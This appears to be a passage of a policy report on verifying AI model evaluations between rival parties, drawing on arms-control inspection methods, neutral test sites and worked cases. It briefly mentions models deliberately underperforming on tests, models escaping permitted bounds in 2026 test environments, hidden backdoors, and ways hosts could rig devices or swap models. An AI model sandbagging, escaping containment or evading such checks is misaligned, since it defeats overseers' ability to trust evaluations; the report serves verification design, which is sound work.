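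The convention's exit checks would not protect model weights. Inspectors log and photograph vehicles leaving a site and can inspect them, but people on foot and private cars are exempt. A chemical plant is too large for a person to carry out, but the 1 TB weights file in the earlier example fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Copying the file also leaves the original in place, so checking what remains wouldn't reveal the theft. An AI test site therefore has to search people and cut network connections before the weights arrive.

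The time limits are also too long for AI. Chemical weapons production can leave traces that last for days or much longer, but a host with 108 hours could move a hidden model elsewhere and overwrite the disks.

States have also never used challenge inspections, so the rules are untested on a host that another state has formally challenged. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. The organisation has instead sent inspectors on ad hoc missions to Syria and elsewhere. It still trains for challenge inspections, but 51 members had not yet told it where inspectors should enter their country.

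Requesting an inspection amounts to a public accusation, which is probably one reason no state has requested one. An AI agreement could avoid the need for accusations by requiring a test of every model above some threshold.

### Measuring a warhead behind a barrier

Shrouds don't help when inspectors need to examine the secret object itself. The radiation from a warhead can confirm that it contains plutonium, but detailed measurements could also reveal its design. To protect the design, an information barrier processes the measurements inside a closed device and displays only the information both sides agreed to share.

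The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, so that the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* counts a method for doing this without revealing weapons secrets among the most important results. The method checks whether plutonium is present, how much there is, and which isotopes (forms of the element) it contains.

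A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built a device of this kind, the AVNG. *AVNG system objectives and concept* gives its thresholds as more than 2 kg of plutonium and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. An inspector would learn that an object passed, but not whether it contained 3 kg or 5 kg of plutonium. The laboratory demonstrated the device to Russian and American visitors in June 2009. The initiative had ended years earlier as political relations changed.

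An enclave that releases only an agreed score is an information barrier for software. However, AI test results are rarely simple enough to show as a coloured light. A model's score depends on the prompts, tools and marking rules, whereas the isotope ratio of a piece of plutonium doesn't depend on who measures it. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could fall above or below 100 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. A model may also deliberately underperform.

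Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states testing each other's models would need to ensure that they have the right model, that the process is secure for both sides, and that the tests are effective. They warn that even if states solve the first two problems, important properties may remain impossible to verify because the science of evaluation is immature. Barriers can help with the first two. To help with the third, a barrier could report whether the model answered more than 600 of the institute's 1,000 biology questions correctly, but experts would still have to decide whether that score meant the model was dangerous. If they need to read the answers to decide, the barrier has to let through much more information.

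### The British and Norwegian exercises

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in which the two countries tested managed access together with an information barrier. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, and Britain, which has them, played the inspecting state, "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The two countries designed the information barrier jointly, and each built one. It showed a green light if it found enough of the declared material and a red light if it didn't, then deleted its data. The inspectors used it four times, and it confirmed the material each time.

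Torland's staff checked the inspectors with a metal detector and took their phones and watches. They issued numbered notepads and read the notes before the notes left the secure area. The inspectors sealed containers and rooms, marking each seal with a random pattern of glitter in glue. Later, in a room outside the secure area where they could use their own computers, they compared photographs of the glitter to check that nobody had replaced a seal.

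These measures would transfer easily to a server room. The institute's staff would also need a separate room where they could grade answers and discuss the next test without the developer listening. Both sides should plan for the problems that came up in Norway. Some seals peeled off painted walls. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts, which gave some inspectors a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

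A second exercise took place at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, this time with the British as hosts. They were instructed to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and couldn't find out how the containers were made. They therefore couldn't judge how well the seals or the radiation detector would work, and left with an incomplete understanding of the site.

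The two governments concluded that ad hoc visits are unlikely to be very useful because a cautious host will restrict them heavily. They recommend agreeing on detailed procedures beforehand. For the biology test, the company should therefore see the full list of requested measurements, but not the test questions, before the institute's staff travel. The company can then judge whether results that are harmless separately would reveal a secret when combined.

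Friendly relations can mislead inspectors too. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Hosts and inspectors became friendlier as the 2009 exercise went on, and the two governments warn that people can mistake the trust that comes from friendliness for confidence in the inspection. METR's social ties to AI companies carry the same risk. A good procedure should give an evaluator high confidence even when it distrusts the company.

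Neither exercise solved what the two governments call the initialization problem, which is proving that a sealed container held a real bomb at the start. The inspectors could follow the container from room to room, but the information barrier showed only that its contents were consistent with a bomb. By 2015, Britain and Norway had tested an improved barrier on real plutonium samples, but they still described it as a research tool.

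AI evaluators, like warhead inspectors, can be given the wrong item to test, because a company can submit a model that isn't its strongest. Unlike a warhead, a model could also be switched by the host between two questions without breaking a seal. Model fingerprints reduce this risk if the evaluator can trust the machine that computes them.

The institute could also check the company's answers by repeating some of the work. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nacicankaya reports that re-running a model on identical hardware can identify the conditions that produced an output. The institute could record every answer and reproduce a random sample from the agreed weights on a second machine, perhaps in one of the jointly trusted data centres that Scher and Thiergart discuss. If the company had used another model for 5% of the answers, re-running 60 would give about a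 95% chance of detecting the substitution. This works only if the two models' answers differ and the second machine has not been compromised.

### Two sides, one device

According to *Information barriers and authentication*, an information barrier must not release classified information to the inspector, and the inspector must be convinced that the display accurately represents what the device measured. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, Marleau (2015) calls the host's process of gaining confidence "certification" and the inspector's "authentication".

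The two processes conflict because anything that hides the measurements from the inspector can also hide cheating. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) describes a "hidden switch" that would let the host force a false result. The host could then pass off a fake warhead and keep the real one. The inspector could check for a switch by handling the device last, but then the host would worry that the inspector had added a transmitter.

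MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose this procedure:

1. The two sides develop the device together.
2. The host checks and approves several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the visit and one or more to take home. Both sides seal any that remain, as spares.
4. The inspector examines the copies taken home.
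5. The two sides test the chosen device together.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host never lets the inspector handle the chosen copy alone, but the inspector can take other copies apart. The host can't rig only the chosen copy because it doesn't know in advance which one the inspector will use.

Suppose there are ten copies of a device and the inspector examines three. If the host has rigged one, the inspector has a 3 in 10 chance of examining it. If the host has rigged five, only 10 of the 120 sets of three contain no rigged device, so the chance of catching the host is about 92%. But the host gains only if it escapes detection and the inspector then picks a rigged device from the remaining seven.

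| Rigged devices out of ten | Chance of catching the host | Chance that a rigged device goes undetected and into use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 6.0% |
| 8 or more | 100% | 0% |

A host that rigs one device has only a 30% chance of being caught, but that is still three times its chance of succeeding. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the host valued success more than three times as much as avoiding exposure. Examining six devices would raise that ratio to six. This is a useful way to choose how many devices to examine, since nacicankaya argues that verification should make the expected return from cheating negative.

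These odds assume that an examination always finds the rigging. If it worked only half the time, the chance of catching a host that had rigged one device would fall to 15%. The inspector also has to keep track of the devices after choosing them. *Random selection as a confidence building tool* warns that the method can be trusted only as far as the inspector has continuous knowledge of both the device in use and the one under examination. A host that could swap the chosen device overnight could get around the random selection.

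For an AI test, the institute could pick at random from ten servers. An eight-GPU server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and the parties could reuse most of the spares afterwards. Random selection would work well against devices added to a few machines, such as the equipment in the 2025 memory attacks. It would do much less against a back door in the chip's design, because every server would have the same flaw and an examination could easily miss it among tens of billions of transistors. Britain and Norway avoided this problem by building their information barrier from simple commercial parts that inspectors could check. Software doesn't need random selection because the parties can compare the fingerprint of every copy.

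The institute has to examine the servers before the test, because it can't fully inspect a server that has held the company's weights. Norway and the United Kingdom faced a similar limit and found that inspectors could check every module after use except the one that processed the data. At an AI site, the parties could destroy the disks and memory and let the institute take away parts that never stored secrets.

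Inspectors can also test a device on objects whose contents they know. *AVNG system demonstration* describes an open mode that displays all the data when the object is unclassified. Such a test could expose a faulty device but might miss a hidden switch, which the operator could leave off during the check. Mixing known objects with secret ones in a random order makes the switch harder to use. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies a software security technique to the same problem by comparing how equipment responds to sequences of varied inputs. In a demonstration with a radiation detector, the technique revealed two types of tampering despite random noise in the measurements.

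An AI evaluator could use known models in the same way. It could prepare one model that had learned the answers to some harmless questions and another that hadn't, then run both through the sealed system alongside the company's model. If the system gave both known models the same score, something would be wrong. The company shouldn't be able to tell which model is running, so this check works better when someone else operates the machine.

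### Comparing warheads without learning about them

In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret measurement. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number without revealing that number. If each cup contains 30, she prepares two buckets with 70 marbles each. Bob decides at random which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. He finds 100 in each, but he can't work out from this that the cups held 30.

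If the cups contained different numbers, Alice could fill the buckets to compensate, but she would have to guess how Bob would pair them and would guess wrong half the time. Her chance of going undetected through five rounds, with fresh cups and buckets each time, would be about 3%.

The warhead version compares a suspect warhead with a reference that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through each warhead into a set of detectors. The host has secretly preloaded the detectors with the complement of what a genuine warhead would produce, which corresponds to the 70 marbles. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, apart from random noise. The inspector chooses which preloaded set goes behind which warhead, so a host with a fake has to guess the pairing.

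In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the comparison using arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. Neutrons left visible bubbles in their detectors, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The technique could show whether two hidden arrangements matched without revealing either one.

The inspector still has to give up a lot of control. R&D World quotes Marleau's objection that the reference data, the preloading and the detector would all be off limits to the inspector, and that the host would take the measurement. He thinks this makes the result hard to trust, and has worked with colleagues on a way for inspectors to control the authentication during the measurement.

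Fingerprints of model weights already serve much the same purpose with very little effort. An evaluator that has tested one copy can apply its findings to another with the same fingerprint, settings and safeguards. But the fingerprints stop matching after any change to the weights, even one that doesn't affect the model's abilities. More importantly, comparing fingerprints can't show what a model can do, so someone still has to test the reference copy.

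The method also needs a genuine reference. Glaser and colleagues suggested taking a warhead from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence. An evaluator could similarly use the model a company sells to the public as the reference, but only after its release.

### The 1988 joint experiment

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions on site. They had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, and American officials doubted that distant earthquake sensors could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

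The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the rate at which it shortened indicated the size of the explosion. The hosts worried that the cable might also pick up electrical signals that revealed the bomb's design, so the equipment had to block those signals. A 1990 protocol to the treaty allowed such measurements, and both countries ratified it that year. The protocol also used a form of random selection with the roles reversed. The visitors brought two identical sets of equipment, and the hosts chose one for the measurement and could examine the other.

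Because each country was both host and visitor, neither could demand intrusive access without expecting the same demand in return. The United States and China could copy this arrangement by each testing one of the other's models under the same rules, with each model staying in its own country. The exchange would be less equal than in 1988 if one country's model were much more advanced, because that country would have more to lose from a leak.

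The explosion also destroyed the bomb, so the visitors had nothing left to steal, and its yield was a single number that both sides could compare with an agreed limit. Model weights survive a test, and the two governments have not agreed on a limit for what a model may be able to do. They could still begin as the superpowers did, with a joint experiment before settling the final rules. If they used a model whose weights are already public, both sides could practise the searches, seals and random draws without risking a secret model.

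## Testing in a neutral third country

As of December 2026, no neutral country is publicly known to have run a site where two parties that distrust each other test closed frontier models. Researchers have proposed such sites, but the closest real example is the pilot that Singapore's institute joined, which ran on the developer's own cloud. The best evidence on how well a neutral site might work comes from centres where governments inspected older technology, such as Kaspersky's antivirus software and Huawei's telecoms equipment.

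A neutral site makes most sense when the developer and the evaluator come from rival states. Suppose an American government institute wants to put secret biology questions to a closed Chinese model, and neither side will send its secrets to the other's country. If they run the test in Geneva, neither government's police can seize the machines. But both sides have to send their secrets abroad, while a test on the developer's premises would keep the weights at home.

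Tlaie and Farrell explain why inspectors can't just visit the developer. States may see foreign evaluators as an intrusion on their sovereignty and fear that they will spy, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to send inspectors both sides accept. A neutral site avoids the intrusion because no foreign official enters the developer's country, but the fear of spying remains because the weights sit in a building the developer doesn't fully control.

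### Escrow and the mutually trusted data centre

The simplest proposal is evaluation escrow. It works like escrow in property sales, where a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller hands over the deeds. The developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions to an organisation that both trust. That organisation runs the test on its own secure computers, reports the result, and proves that it has deleted everything. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, already does this with little security. Competitors submit a model and get back its score on data they never see.

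Escrow puts all the trust in one organisation, which holds both sides' secrets. Nobody can reliably prove that those secrets have been deleted, so the simplest version would depend on harsh confidentiality contracts. Moving a large model off its developer's custom computing systems is also difficult. One variant leaves the model where it is and sends an international official to set up the test inside the developer's data centre and make sure the logs and questions are deleted. This avoids moving the model but raises the sovereignty objection again.

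Scher and Thiergart propose a "mutually trusted data center", which relies less on one organisation's honesty. It would have to keep the model and the test questions from leaking and stop the developer from faking the results. Its security would come from better-protected chips, a limit on how much information can leave, and on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimated in November 2024 that it would take one to six years, which means between late 2025 and late 2030.

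The chips are probably the main reason the range is so wide. Scher and Thiergart doubt that two rival states could both trust existing chips, and think new ones might be necessary. A low-technology version would rely more on guards, isolation and restrictions on staff. It could be ready sooner, but governments would have to accept more intrusive arrangements. It would also suit tests in which evaluators fine-tune the model or study its internals, because the two sides wouldn't need to approve every piece of code in advance.

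A secure building doesn't prove that the developer brought the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could watch for signs that a country is using far more capable models than the one it submitted. They concede that this would work poorly for models used mainly in AI research or cyber operations, which are hard to observe from outside.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would use a similar data centre more broadly, to help states check each other's compliance with rules on AI development. Special hardware in ordinary data centres would record what the chips were doing, and a "mutually verified data center" would run checks without exposing either side's secrets. They think states cannot verify compliance with such rules today but could after about five years of serious effort. They think states can already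 verify agreements to pool resources in a joint institution, because members can see how it uses what they contribute. A jointly owned test site would have some of this advantage, though its members could watch the building much more easily than check the chips.

### What founding a site takes

The test site's founders need an agreement with the host state that keeps its police and courts away from the machines. The agreement Estonia and Luxembourg signed in 2017 is a useful model. Estonia keeps backups of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre, where they are protected much as if they were in an embassy. The site would need similar protection for its servers, the evaluators' notes and the results.

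Such immunity binds only the host country. It wouldn't stop an order under America's CLOUD Act, so the operator should own its machines rather than rent them from an American cloud company. Because immunity for staff could protect an employee who steals the weights, the agreement should say who can waive it and how quickly. The host could also cancel the agreement under foreign pressure, so the notice period should be long enough to finish any test and then remove the secrets.

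Most tests need only a few servers, which the two sides can pick at random from a larger stock, but US export rules can make the hardware difficult to get and keep running. If the chips are American, the US government can refuse an export licence or block spare parts later. A licence may also require the site to let American officials check that the chips are still there, which conflicts with a promise that nobody may enter without both sides' consent. Chinese chips raise legal problems too. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, so American evaluators might need written permission before working on them.

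Guarding the site takes more people than running the test. If each side keeps two guards on duty at all hours, each of the four posts needs about five people to cover nights, weekends and leave, so the site would need around 20 guards. The technical staff would be harder to find, since they must understand frontier models and have no obligations to either side.

Limits on outside contact work best when a secret expires. China isolates the people who write its national university entrance exam until students sit it, when the questions stop being secret. An engineer who has seen a model's architecture or a weapons question will still remember it after going home, and a government could pressure the engineer's family. The site should therefore let as few people as possible see either secret, even among those who live on the premises.

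Joint locks on the server room give each side a veto over entry, which a developer could use to stall a test that was going badly. Letting the site's operator open the room with only one side present would end the deadlock, but the operator and that side could then cheat together. Keeping the veto but penalizing its use is safer. For instance, if one side refuses entry for more than a day, the machines could shut down and the other side could be allowed to publish the refusal.

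The founders also need a rule for destroying copies of the weights and the questions. Both sides can watch a machine shred the disks, but that doesn't prove nobody made another copy earlier. The developer can reduce the risk by storing the weights only in encrypted form and having its own staff hold the key until the test begins. If the disks are destroyed right away, nobody can repeat the test if the institute later disputes a score, so the site could keep them sealed for two weeks, say, and then destroy them unless a dispute is open.

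Hostile parties can settle disputes in a neutral country, but the process can be slow. In 1981, Iran and the United States created a claims tribunal in The Hague, with three judges from each country and three from elsewhere. It has decided thousands of cases and still had work left more than 40 years later. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so a small technical panel would have to rule on access within a day or two, leaving claims for money to ordinary arbitration. Because the losing side might ignore a ruling, the developer and the evaluator could each pay a deposit before the test. The tribunal used a similar arrangement, paying successful American claimants from an account that Iran had funded.

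### Kaspersky's centre in Zurich

Even a well-run site may not persuade anyone. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tried to regain trust by moving some of its operations to a neutral country. In September 2017, the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its products because it feared that Moscow could use them to spy. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, so the government could have this fear even if nobody had found a flaw. In November 2018, Kaspersky opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich and began moving the processing of European users' suspicious files from Russia to Switzerland.

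Government agencies and business customers could visit the centre to read Kaspersky's source code, updates and threat detection rules. They could also build the software from that code and check that it matched the version on sale. Kaspersky ran the centre itself, and visitors have published little about what they found, so it is hard to judge how thorough the reviews were.

The centre didn't win back the American government or prevent new restrictions. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency warned against using Kaspersky's products. A court in Cologne let the warning stand, reasoning that programmers in Russia might still be able to reach data stored in Switzerland, and that the software was too complex and changed too often for anyone to check it constantly. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United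 States. The company had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, but that would not have reduced the Russian government's power over it.

A model test avoids part of this problem because the weights stay fixed during the test. But a good result in Geneva would apply only to the copy tested, and a government that distrusts the developer's home country might ban the model anyway. Before paying for a neutral site, the two sides should agree on what decision the result will affect.

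### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Outsiders closely supervised Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury, England, although it was not on neutral ground. The Chinese company opened it in 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to know whether Huawei's equipment was safe for British phone and internet networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances.

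In 2013, a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei's employees were checking Huawei's products. After a review, the government kept the arrangement, partly because employees could get code and answers from the company more easily than outsiders could. In 2014, it added an oversight board under a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Every year, auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was independent enough of Huawei's headquarters.

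The reviewers could read the source code, but in 2018 the board reported that they couldn't reliably trace the code they had examined to the software running in British networks. An AI evaluator has the same problem when it can't tell whether the model it tested is the one on sale. The 2019 report described a product that was very hard to keep secure because it contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. The board could offer only "limited assurance" about the risks. British officials blamed the flaws on poor engineering and didn't think the Chinese state had planted them.

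These findings did reach buyers, because the centre told network operators about the flaws. The findings probably also influenced the government's decision in January 2020 to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and cap its share of the rest at 35%, since the official security advice cited the company's poor engineering. In July 2020, the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. This ban was a response to new American sanctions, not directly to the centre's findings. The sanctions cut Huawei off from its usual chip supply, and security officials doubted that they could keep vouching for equipment built with unfamiliar replacements.

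The public learned much more from Banbury than from Zurich, mainly because a government-led board reported publicly on it most years. A neutral AI site would need a similar right to publish, whoever employs its staff. Banbury also shows that the trade policy of a country outside the arrangement can undermine years of inspection work.

### Switzerland and Singapore

Switzerland and Singapore are two of the most plausible hosts for a test between rivals. Both have long hosted international bodies and meetings between hostile governments.

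| | Switzerland | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Neutral and outside NATO, but adopted EU sanctions on Russia in 2022 | No formal alliance with the United States, but lets American forces use its bases; also holds exercises with China's |
| Immunity | A 2007 law covers many kinds of international body, but not ordinary companies | A law dating from 1948 lets the government grant immunity to international organisations |
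| Local law to settle first | Foreign officials need permission to carry out official acts on Swiss soil | Police can require people to decrypt data, with the public prosecutor's authorisation |
| American chips | Not among the five countries named in the November 2026 licence rule | Licence required since November 2026, with an exemption for American-owned companies |
| Relevant experience | Runs Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips | Its AI safety institute took part in the Google pilot |

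Switzerland's record of discretion is weaker than its reputation. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. In 2009, under American pressure, Swiss regulators ordered the bank UBS to hand over the names of some American clients despite the country's banking secrecy. A Chinese developer could reasonably worry that something similar would happen if its model were tested there.

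Singapore has close relations with both Washington and Beijing, and depends on both. The US chip licence would be a small obstacle if the US government wanted the test, since it could grant one. The licence matters more if a Chinese developer wants a British or European institute to test its model, because Washington could then block a test it had no part in. A Chinese developer would also have to move its model weights out of China, which the draft Chinese export controls may restrict.

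Switzerland seems the better choice on chips and legal experience, while Singapore has already worked on a test in which both sides had secrets to protect. In either country, neutrality would not make up for a badly guarded server room. For close allies such as Britain and the United States, a third country would mostly add another government to worry about.

### What the United States and China have agreed

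The US and China discussed AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, but the published accounts mention no agreement to inspect each other's models or build a shared test site. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the preparatory talks in September left out chip export controls, which would largely determine what hardware a neutral site could use.

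At their summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A government could report a model's escape from a test through the channel without letting anyone examine the model.

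On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This doesn't commit either government to giving the other access to its country's models, because they can exchange methods while each tests only its own.

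Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would also be very hard to verify at a test site, because a model's answers don't show who gives the orders in a command centre.

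Outside experts disagree about whether the dialogue should aim for inspections. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and considers even agreed red lines on cyberattacks and biosecurity too ambitious for the next phase. The think tank IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, so that a stronger agreement is possible later. These positions are compatible if the preparation is technical and doesn't commit anyone to an inspection.

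Much of this preparation remains to be done. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, finds that the possible verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Officials could start by agreeing on the requirements for a neutral server room, such as who would guard it, what would be allowed to leave it and how both sides would check the chips. They could do this without either government showing the other a model.

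## Choosing a site: three worked cases

No site is best for every test. A developer's premises protect weights well and secret questions badly, while a classified government building does roughly the opposite. A planner therefore has to start from the particular test:

1. List what the test would expose on each side, and what the model could reach outside it.
2. Strike out every site where the law forbids one of those exposures, unless a licence could arrive in time.
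3. Strike out every site that can't give the evaluator the access the test needs.
4. Compare the remaining sites on weight custody, evaluator independence, jurisdiction and containment.
5. Write down which fact would show that the choice was wrong, and who will check it.

Steps 2 and 3 come before the comparison because strong security can't make up for an unlawful transfer or a test that can't answer the evaluator's question. Charnock and colleagues doubt that a developer can make up for withholding one kind of access by offering more of another. A hidden backdoor, for example, is very hard to find from a model's answers alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

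The parties should complete step 5 before they sign anything, because once they have paid lawyers and bought servers, both will find reasons to carry on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true.

| Site | Weight custody | Evaluator independence | Jurisdiction | Containment |
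|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Strongest, with no second copy | Weakest, because the developer can read the questions and end access | Developer's country; foreign evaluators may need licences | Depends on the developer, whose engineers can stop a run quickly |
| Government facility | Weaker if the government holds a copy | Strong against the developer, weaker against the government | Host government; suits classified questions | Strong on a separate, isolated network |
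| Enclave on the developer's cloud | Strong, because the weights stay with the developer | Questions stay hidden unless the developer cheats | Countries of the data centre and the cloud company | Strong if offline; rules out tests that need the internet |
| Enclave at an independent host | A second copy, which an attacker with physical access might read | Stronger, because the host has no stake in the result | Countries of the data centre and its owner | Same as on the developer's cloud |
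| Neutral third country | A second copy under joint guard | Potentially strong, but untried | An agreement can keep out local courts but not foreign orders | Strong if offline, but untried |

The sites differ less in containment than the table suggests. In the summer of 2026, models went outside their permitted bounds in the UK institute's environment, in OpenAI's own and in tests involving the contractor Irregular. The type of site mattered less than whether someone had checked the connections. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in the Meta case, a misconfiguration let the model reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability.

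### Case A: classified biology questions

A British government institute wants to put classified biology questions to an American company's unreleased model. It needs only text answers, so AL1 access is enough.

The institute would expose its questions and marking scheme, and the company would expose its weights, its inference code and a version of the model that doesn't refuse to answer. The answers also need protection, because a good answer to a classified question may itself be classified. The model needs no tools or network connection, so it has little opportunity to harm outsiders.

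The institute can't legally send classified questions to the company's API, an ordinary commercial data centre or a neutral country's test site, even with an enclave's encryption. This leaves cleared facilities in Britain and the United States.

No American export control currently names model weights, but the US government's position on British testing changed within weeks in 2026. On 25 September, Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them. On 12 October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited a *Telegraph* report that the administration had dropped its request that companies withhold unreleased models from the institute. The administration could renew that request just as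 quickly.

Both cleared sites can deliver text answers, so the choice depends on custody and independence. The first choice is the British facility, where the institute keeps its questions and answers, marks them with its own experts and decides what to publish. The company gives up custody of one copy of its weights, so it needs strong terms in return. It could supply the server itself, keep the weights encrypted until its own staff start the test, and share control of the locks on the room. An enclave on that server would also help protect the weights from curious officials, though a state with physical access to the machine could probably defeat it.

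The two sides should plan for crashes. The error logs would contain classified questions, so the company's engineers couldn't read them without clearances. The institute could try to reproduce the fault with mock questions, or the company could get two or three engineers cleared in advance.

Sharing a dangerous version of a model with the institute has some precedent. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the institute models without guardrails in 2025, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, to test for biological misuse. Handing over the weights would go further. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. The company and the institute should therefore rehearse with a public model.

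The company may also refuse. Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September 2026 release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that only selected American organisations could use the new model, but found no explanation for the different treatment.

The fallback is a classified American site, arranged through CAISI. A company is more likely to accept this because the weights stay in the country. The institute would have to share its questions with the American government and might need its consent to publish. The institute should also check whether the company's agreement with CAISI allows classified testing. The May 2026 agreements do, while The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic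 as covering joint safety assessments and research.

If the United States again objected to sharing unreleased models with Britain, the ranking of these two sites would reverse. The institute should also ask officials to check the classification of each question. If only 50 of 1,000 questions are classified, and the other 950 together reveal nothing secret, those 950 could go to an enclave at an independent host. The company might agree to this arrangement much sooner.

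### Case B: six weeks inside a very large model

A nonprofit wants to study the activations of a closed model with one trillion parameters, and to fine-tune it to see whether that brings out dangerous abilities. It needs six weeks, or about 30 working days, which meets AL3's requirement of more than 20.

The company would expose its activations and architecture. It would also have to guard every fine-tuned version, since each is in effect a new model that may have lost its safeguards. The nonprofit would expose its probes and its training examples, which show what dangers it suspects. Its staff would also remember what they learned, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

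The law allows most sites, provided that any foreign staff have the licences they need. A classified government facility would admit only people with clearances, so most nonprofits could not use it.

The access requirement rules out enclaves for now. Pour Demain has read a large model's activations inside an enclave, but the published pilots don't include fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also needs far more memory than answering questions. Adjusting every weight usually takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store the planned changes and running averages of earlier ones as well as the weights. A trillion parameters would need about 16 TB, or at least 114 H200 chips in 15 servers, while Pour Demain's prototype needed only one server.

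A method called LoRA takes less computing power than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Lermen and colleagues in which LoRA undid the safety training of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The nonprofit could use LoRA to test whether someone with little computing power could remove the safeguards. But full fine-tuning might still bring out a dangerous ability that LoRA did not.

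The developer's premises are the first choice, because the company already has enough chips there and doesn't have to send out a second copy of the model. The nonprofit should get its own part of a cluster, cut off from the systems that serve customers so that an altered model can't reach them. The nonprofit's analysis has to run there too, because raw activations are too large to export under a useful egress limit. The contract should name the layers the nonprofit can read and let it run its own probes and training methods without asking permission each time.

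The fallback is to put a second copy of the weights in a guarded research centre outside the company. The centre would need the company's inference code and a cluster similar to the company's, so the move could take longer than the test.

The first choice depends on the company allowing the full analysis. If it allows access to only a few layers and only approved probes, the nonprofit has to compare a shallow test on the company's premises with a deeper one elsewhere.

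### The break-even point in case B

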